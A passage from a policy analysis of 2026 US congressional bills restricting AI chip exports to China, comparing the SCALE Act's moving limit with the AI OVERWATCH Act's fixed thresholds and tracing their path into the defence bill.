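Under the bill, a Chinese chip can set the limit when its output would meet only a quarter of demand. If the other three-quarters is going unmet, most American chips would add to China's total instead of replacing Huawei's. The aggregate cap is meant to deal with this, but it conflicts with the rest of the bill.

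### The conflict between the bill's aims

American companies could crowd Huawei out of its home market only by selling enough chips that Chinese buyers no longer wanted Huawei's. Huawei can currently sell everything it makes, and its customers would not start to leave until American companies had filled China's chip shortage.

Chinese companies' reported orders for 2 million H200s give a rough idea of the size of that shortage, though they may be inflated. In computing power, 2 million H200s equal about 12 percent of the American stock at the end of 2025. If that stock grew to 2.5 times its size in 2026, they would still equal nearly 5 percent of it, the whole cap. China's existing chips, which probably exceed the cap already, would add to that total. The cap would therefore stop American sales long before they took any customers from Huawei.

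The bill's supporters could reply that each American chip sold would eventually replace a Chinese one, leaving China's total stock unchanged. In that case, the cap would not matter. But this could happen only after the shortage ended, and only if Huawei then cut production. Beijing could prevent that by buying Huawei's chips for state projects or keeping American ones out.

Sales too small to displace Huawei might still keep some Chinese developers on CUDA. That aim is more modest than crowding out Chinese chipmakers, and it is roughly the one given in AI Frontiers, of keeping "some Chinese developers" with American chips. Congress could make the bill consistent by adopting the modest aim in Section 2, or by keeping the larger aim and raising the cap, which would mean accepting a much smaller American lead.

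### Whether a rising limit rewards Chinese progress

Under a moving limit, when Huawei begins making a better chip in quantity, Chinese AI companies can buy a better American chip too. This helps those companies but gives Huawei a competitor. Under a low fixed limit, a Chinese chipmaker that passes the threshold faces no American competition above it, and that protection becomes more valuable each time its chips improve.

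If Huawei's Ascend 960 passed the production test, for example, Commerce could raise the limit enough for Nvidia to apply to sell the H200. Alibaba would benefit, but Huawei would face a rival with tested software just when it most needed customers for its new chip. In an open market, that competition should reduce the profit from developing the 960 and perhaps the money available for its successor.

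This argument assumes an open market, which China's chip market is not. Beijing can bar the H200, as it barred the H20, and keep the 960's customers for Huawei. It can also subsidise Huawei's next chip regardless of what the 960 earns. The moving limit would then do little to slow Huawei, but would let Beijing import better chips whenever it found them useful.

As China's chips improved, the moving limit would let it buy American chips only slightly better than its own. The gain in quantity could be much larger, because American companies can make far more chips than Huawei can. However, the aggregate cap works against the moving limit, because every additional chip Huawei makes counts towards the 5 percent. Unless the American stock grew fast enough to compensate, Chinese progress would let American companies sell better chips but fewer of them.

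## April to December 2026: what Congress and the Commerce Department did next

The House Foreign Affairs Committee had not advanced Moolenaar's SCALE Act by August, when the last recorded House action on it was still its referral to committee on 15 April. On 22 April the committee approved a different chip bill, the one requiring a State Department study.

Other export bills advanced much further in Congress. By early December 2026, leaders in both chambers had agreed to attach three of them to the annual defence bill. The most important for AI chips is the AI OVERWATCH Act, which names the same countries of concern as the SCALE Act but sets fixed limits and gives Congress advance notice of sales.

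### What the AI OVERWATCH Act would restrict

The Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House version on 21 January, about a week after Commerce opened H200 sales to case-by-case review. According to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026), the Republican chairman, Brian Mast, based the final wording partly on "technical assistance" from the Trump administration. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, had introduced a bill in December to ban H200 sales, but he praised Mast's bill as a bipartisan compromise.

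Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) on 30 April. It sorts data centre chips into two tiers, and a chip enters a tier by reaching any one of its thresholds:

| | Covered chips | Restricted chips |
|---|---|---|
| What Commerce must do | Notify Congress at least 30 days before approving a licence | Refuse every licence |
| Computing power | TPP of 4,800; or 2,400 with a density of 1.6; or 1,600 with a density of 3.2 | TPP of 21,000; or 1,600 with a density of 21 |
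| Bandwidth (GB/s) | Memory of 1,400; interconnect of 1,100; or 1,700 for the two combined | No threshold |
| Chips first marketed after 1 January 2026 | Same thresholds | The computing power thresholds for covered chips |

The drafters seem to have set the restricted tier just above the H200, as BIS did with its January rule. Both use a TPP threshold of 21,000. The density threshold of 21 is even closer to the H200. A chip with the same logic die area as the H200, 814 square millimetres, would reach it at a TPP of about 17,100 (21 × 814), 8 percent above the H200's. Nvidia's Blackwell chips easily exceed the TPP threshold.

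The H20 falls below every computing power threshold, but the bill would still cover it because its memory bandwidth is nearly three times the memory bandwidth threshold. The bill would therefore write into law the approach Commerce took in April 2025, when it stopped H20 sales because of the chip's bandwidth.

#### The rule for new chips

Under the rule for chips first marketed after 1 January 2026, Nvidia could not sell China a new chip designed to have slightly less computing power than the H200. A new chip would have to stay below the October 2023 thresholds, which in practice means a TPP below 2,400. This is because a chip that reached 2,400 with a density under 1.6 would need more than 1,500 square millimetres of logic, almost twice the area of the H200's die.

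But the rule leaves out memory bandwidth. A new chip with the H20's computing power and density but twice its memory bandwidth would be covered rather than restricted, so Commerce could license it after notifying Congress. Nvidia could again design a chip for China that pairs limited computing power with high memory bandwidth, as it did with the H20.

The bill also excludes products that are "not designed or marketed for use in a data center". This may matter for the RTX Pro 5500. Chinese internet companies reportedly ordered more than 3 million of these graphics cards. If Nvidia markets the card only for workstations, the bill does not apply, even if a buyer installs many of them in a data centre. If Nvidia markets it for data centres and first did so in 2026, Commerce might have to refuse every sale.

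#### What Commerce would have to certify

Before approving a covered chip, Commerce would send the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees the application, the proposed licence and several certifications. It would then wait 30 days, or 60 if it sent the documents between 10 July and 7 September. The Senate text creates no special vote for this period, so Congress would have to pass an ordinary law to stop a sale, and the President could veto it. This check is weak, but it avoids the constitutional problem with the SCALE Act's committee veto.

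The certifications could restrict sales more than the waiting period does. Commerce would have to certify that enforceable mechanisms exist to ensure that the buyer "has not, does not, and will not" support China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, even indirectly. It would also have to certify that the US government has no information suggesting otherwise. It is hard to see how Commerce could make these certifications for Tencent, which the Defense Department lists as a Chinese military company.

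Commerce would also certify that the sale would not harm the American lead in installed computing power. This resembles the SCALE Act's aggregate cap, but it sets no numerical limit, so Commerce would decide what counted as harm. On the median estimates given earlier, the United States had 16.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and China had 1.9 million, a lead of 8.7 to 1. A licence for 100,000 H200s, which have the same TPP as H100s, would reduce the lead to just over 8.2 to 1.

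#### The freeze and the locked thresholds

The Senate bill would cancel all existing licences for covered chips going to countries of concern. Commerce would then refuse new applications, within one business day of receiving them, until 14 days after it sent Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". The bill sets no deadline for the strategy, so an administration could write it quickly to allow sales or delay it to keep the freeze in place.

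The date of the strategy also determines when Commerce can change the thresholds. They would stay locked for 24 months after Commerce submitted it. Commerce could then change them if:

- the change would have no adverse impact on national security;
- Commerce consulted the two committees and updated the strategy at least 30 days beforehand;
- the interagency committee that settles licence disputes approved the change by majority vote.

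The lock prevents Commerce from tightening the rules as well as loosening them, so it could not add a memory threshold to the restricted tier during those two years. It could still refuse individual sales of a chip with very fast memory, because the bill does not require it to approve any sale.

One part of the bill would ease exports by letting American companies that Commerce designated as "trusted" send covered chips to their own data centres in most countries without the usual licences. These companies would have to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States, check who their customers are, and limit ownership by companies from countries of concern to 10 percent. The SCALE Act uses the same percentage to define who counts as an adversary, while the AI OVERWATCH Act keeps the existing headquarters test.

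### Fixed limits and the moving limit compared

The two bills would give different results for most of the chips now in dispute. The table compares the Senate text with a moving limit based on Huawei's 910C. It omits the SCALE Act's aggregate cap, which would probably subject every application for chips below the moving limit to a presumption of denial.

| Chip | AI OVERWATCH Act | SCALE Act |
|---|---|---|
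| H20 | Notice to Congress | Probably outside the bill |
| RTX Pro 6000 for data centres | Notice to Congress | Seller may apply |
| H200 | Notice to Congress | Refused |
| New chip with 110 percent of the 910C's performance | Refused | Seller may apply |
| B200 | Refused | Refused |

The bills treat only the B200 the same way. The AI OVERWATCH Act would leave the H200 open to sale, even though that chip is better than anything Huawei makes, but would bar a new chip only slightly better than Huawei's. The SCALE Act's moving limit is meant to allow such chips.

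The tier open to sale would also shrink over time. Apart from H20-like designs, only chips on the market by 1 January 2026 could stay in it, and manufacturers stop making old chips. Within a few years, American companies might have little left to sell under the Act.

Huawei's plans show how the gap between the two approaches would change:

| Huawei chip | Expected | TPP | Moving limit | Fixed limit, older American chips | Fixed limit, new American chips |
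|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910C | On sale | 12,480 | 13,728 | 21,000 | About 2,400 |
| Ascend 960 | 2027 | 16,000 | 17,600 | 21,000 | About 2,400 |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 32,000 | 35,200 | 21,000 | About 2,400 |

The fixed limit would be looser than the moving limit for older chips until the 970 passed the production test, but the fixed limit for new chips is already far below what Huawei sells. The Stanford study's floor argument implies that a limit that low would be futile, but China's chip shortage weakens that argument here too.

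The fixed limits in the AI OVERWATCH Act are easier to apply, since Nvidia could work out a chip's tier from its specifications and launch date. But the limits would stay at thresholds that suit the products of 2025.

### Tracking, chipmaking machines and cloud rental

The Chip Security Act deals with smuggling. The version that Representative Bill Huizenga submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) would have Commerce consult chipmakers, security experts and academics on mechanisms that are technically feasible and cost-effective. Moolenaar supports the bill, saying it would "make it harder to steal from us", according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. It would also help with a measurement problem in his own bill, the SCALE Act. Estimates of smuggled chips in China differ by more than that bill's entire cap. Location records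 would narrow the range for future shipments, but they would not find chips that smugglers have already delivered.

The MATCH Act would press allied countries to restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines for China. The companies most affected would be ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. If the act worked, Chinese chips would improve more slowly, so a moving limit would also rise more slowly. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, allies would have 150 days to align their controls with America's. Negotiators had softened the servicing rules so that companies like ASML would need American permission to maintain restricted machines in China, rather than being completely banned from doing so.

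The Remote Access Security Act would let Commerce stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. Unlike the SCALE Act, it does not depend on how good China's own chips are. Lawmakers were still pressing for it in November, but leaders left it out of the three bills they agreed to attach to the defence bill.

### The defence bill

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) sets military policy. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, so sponsors of other bills try to attach their proposals to it. Congress tightened controls on computer exports this way in 1997.

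A similar attempt on AI chips, Banks's GAIN AI Act, failed in 2025. It would have required Nvidia and AMD to offer powerful chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries under arms embargoes. The bill passed the Senate, but negotiators left it out of the final defence bill (Bloomberg Law, *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill*, 3 December 2025). According to Faisal, Nvidia had lobbied against it with White House support. Commerce then adopted some of the idea in the supply certifications of its January 2026 rule.

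In June 2026 House members tried again to advance the new bills. Mast submitted the AI OVERWATCH Act, still containing the 24-month lock, to the House Rules Committee as an amendment to the House defence bill. Michael Baumgartner of Washington state submitted the MATCH Act as an amendment (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). House Republicans (2026) announced the defence bill's passage in July.

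The Senate effort made more visible progress. On 14 July, Senator Jim Banks announced in *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) that the Senate defence bill would include a version of the AI OVERWATCH Act. The same package of amendments contained the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act, according to a news report reposted the next day as Banks' *Tech* (2026). Much of the tech industry opposed all three, and the administration had not publicly taken a position. Democrats had just voted against starting debate on the defence bill itself because of its cost and the war with Iran.

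#### How the July version differed

The July version shortened the period attached to the ban on the most advanced chips from two years to 18 months. The ban in the April text has no end date, but Commerce could not change the thresholds for two years. Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026) described the House version as banning Blackwell sales for at least two years, which matches that period. Banks's summary says the new version "extends" Trump's policy for 18 months, which could mean either that the ban expires then or that Commerce may then revise it.

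An 18-month ban that began in December 2026 would end in June 2028. Huawei plans to be selling the Ascend 960 by then, with about three-quarters of the computing power at which the ban starts for older chips. The 970 would pass that level, but it isn't due until 2028 and would take time to reach large volumes. The usual objection to fixed limits, that they fall behind the technology, is therefore less serious for a ban this short than it was for the supercomputer limits of the 1990s.

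The certifications also appear to have become weaker. Commerce would certify that sales of less advanced chips would not reduce American supply, divert factory capacity, break existing rules on who may use the chips and for what, or give unauthorised parties remote access. The existing rules on users are less strict than the April text, which required that a buyer had never indirectly supported China's military. Senator Jim Banks describes the Act as codifying the controls in the January rule, under which Commerce licensed the H200 sales that Moolenaar opposed.

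Beijing objected that the measures threatened global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). In the United States, opponents argued for keeping export controls out of the defence bill altogether. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, made that case in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), warning of harm to the American AI chip industry. The politics had changed by the time his piece appeared in mid-November.

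### The allegations around Nvidia and Megaspeed

In November Jensen Huang stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive after reports of a romantic relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive of the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reports that US authorities suspect Alice Huang of spying for the Chinese government, which Beijing denies. The US government also suspects Megaspeed, an Nvidia partner, of helping China obtain restricted chips. Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang later that month, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

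The case gave the export bills new support. On 12 November House Speaker Mike Johnson said there was "a developing consensus in Congress" on limiting chip exports to China, and that he favoured such limits. Reuters listed four bills that lawmakers were urging their colleagues to pass, but the SCALE Act was not among them. The four were the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act, the MATCH Act and the Remote Access Security Act.

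Lawmakers also criticised Commerce Secretary Lutnick for not adding dozens of Chinese companies to a trade blacklist and questioned the government's oversight of Nvidia's exports. The SCALE Act would rely on the Secretary to estimate Chinese production, choose the metrics and set the limit, so lawmakers who distrust the department's judgement have reason to prefer thresholds written into law.

Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, two days after more than 11 hours of private questioning in the House. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that he acknowledged that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China. He said he believed that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought would divert them to China. A Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang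 or Nvidia.

Huang told the hearing that the smuggling happened further down the supply chain, after computer makers had built Nvidia's chips into their systems. Asked about companies that rent out computing power, he said that their users were "not my customers" and that identifying them was a real problem. The SCALE Act's count of adversary hardware would include these rented chips, so Commerce would need information that Nvidia says it does not have.

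Nvidia had announced on 30 November that it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to install Fleet Intelligence, software that can help locate its chips. Huang told senators that some customers and countries might not accept it. A legal requirement like the one in the Chip Security Act would also cover other chipmakers and would not depend on Nvidia's willingness to lose sales.

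#### Commerce's rule on remote access

On 16 November the Commerce Department issued its own rule on remote access. A few days earlier, Reuters reported that Chinese AI companies had been trying to rent more Nvidia computing power abroad because they feared the allegations would lead Washington to cut off that access.

A rule is quicker to make than a law but easier to undo, as happened with the Biden administration's restriction. The Remote Access Security Act would give Commerce a firmer legal basis to act but, like the SCALE Act's terms on cloud rental, would not require it to do so.

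### Tim Scott's approval on 3 December

The Senate Banking Committee handles export controls in the Senate, so its chairman, Tim Scott, had a say over whether the bills could join the defence package. Scott first supported them publicly on 3 December, according to the Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that House and Senate leaders had already accepted the three measures, so Scott was the last lawmaker whose agreement the sponsors needed.

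Scott gave this approval shortly before opening the hearing with Huang. There, Banks said Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against the GAIN AI Act and asked why Huang now claimed to support it. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, backed all three bills.

Faisal's account of the negotiated terms includes:

- a ban of at least 18 months on selling Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern;
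- a 30-day period in which Congress could block licences for other advanced chips;
- language from Senator Dave McCormick on Chinese companies that use advanced chips in foreign data centres.

McCormick's language would partly overlap with the Remote Access Security Act. None of these terms ties the limit to Chinese production.

The White House had still not endorsed the bills. After the hearing, its spokesman Matthew Middleton told Newsweek that America's most advanced chips must go to American companies and "not Chinese shell companies". His statement is consistent with a ban on Blackwell sales, but it does not make clear whether Trump wanted Congress to write that ban into law or to review H200 licences.

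Negotiators had not released the final defence bill by 4 December. Bloomberg expected it within days, according to Faisal, and the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page listed only the House's own versions. Both chambers would still have to pass the compromise and send it to the President. A measure can drop out at this stage, as the GAIN AI Act did a year earlier, although this time the relevant committee chairmen and the leaders of both chambers had agreed to the additions.

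### What would remain for the SCALE Act

The April text of the AI OVERWATCH Act would require Commerce to write a strategy that assesses China's chip production in fiscal 2026 and 2027 and compares it with that of the United States and its allies. The strategy would also estimate what AI capabilities China would have if it relied entirely on its own chips, machines and components. The July version kept this requirement, though Banks's summary does not list the strategy's contents.

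The same assessment would address the main argument for selling chips to China. Commerce would have to determine whether Beijing would stop or reduce its efforts to make its own AI chips if Chinese companies could buy American ones. The SCALE Act's statement of policy assumes that sales can crowd out Chinese chipmakers, but nothing in the bill requires the government to test this.

But the AI OVERWATCH assessment would happen once and be updated only when Commerce wanted to change the thresholds. Its findings would not alter any limit. The SCALE Act would still add the yearly measurement, the moving limit, the production test and a numerical cap on adversaries' total hardware. It would also extend the controls to companies with more than 10 percent ownership from countries of concern.

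If the SCALE Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act both became law in their present form, a chip would have to satisfy both. With a moving limit based on the 910C, Commerce would refuse the H200 under the SCALE Act and any new chip above the 2023 thresholds under the AI OVERWATCH Act. Among the Nvidia chips compared earlier, that would leave the RTX Pro 6000 and the H20. When Huawei's 960 passed the production test, the moving limit could rise enough to admit the H200. After the 970 passed, it could rise to 35,200, but the fixed ban at 21,000 would remain the effective limit unless it had expired or Commerce had changed it.

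Congress could avoid this by using the moving limit to update the fixed one. When the lock on the thresholds ended, Commerce would have to choose new numbers, and the April text gives it only a general national security standard for doing so. A yearly assessment of Chinese chips would be better evidence than the industry forecasts used for the 2002 increase in the supercomputer threshold. For this assessment, Congress would need only the SCALE Act's measurement provisions, with clearer definitions of demand and of a Chinese-made chip.

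Congress had little time to pass any of it in 2026. LegiList's *AI OVERWATCH Act* page shows that the Senate bill, too, went no further than committee as a standalone bill. It advanced only because its sponsors got it into the defence bill. The 119th Congress ends at noon on 3 January 2027, and bills that have not passed both chambers by then lapse. Moolenaar or another member would then have to reintroduce the SCALE Act in the new Congress, where it would get a new number and start again in committee.
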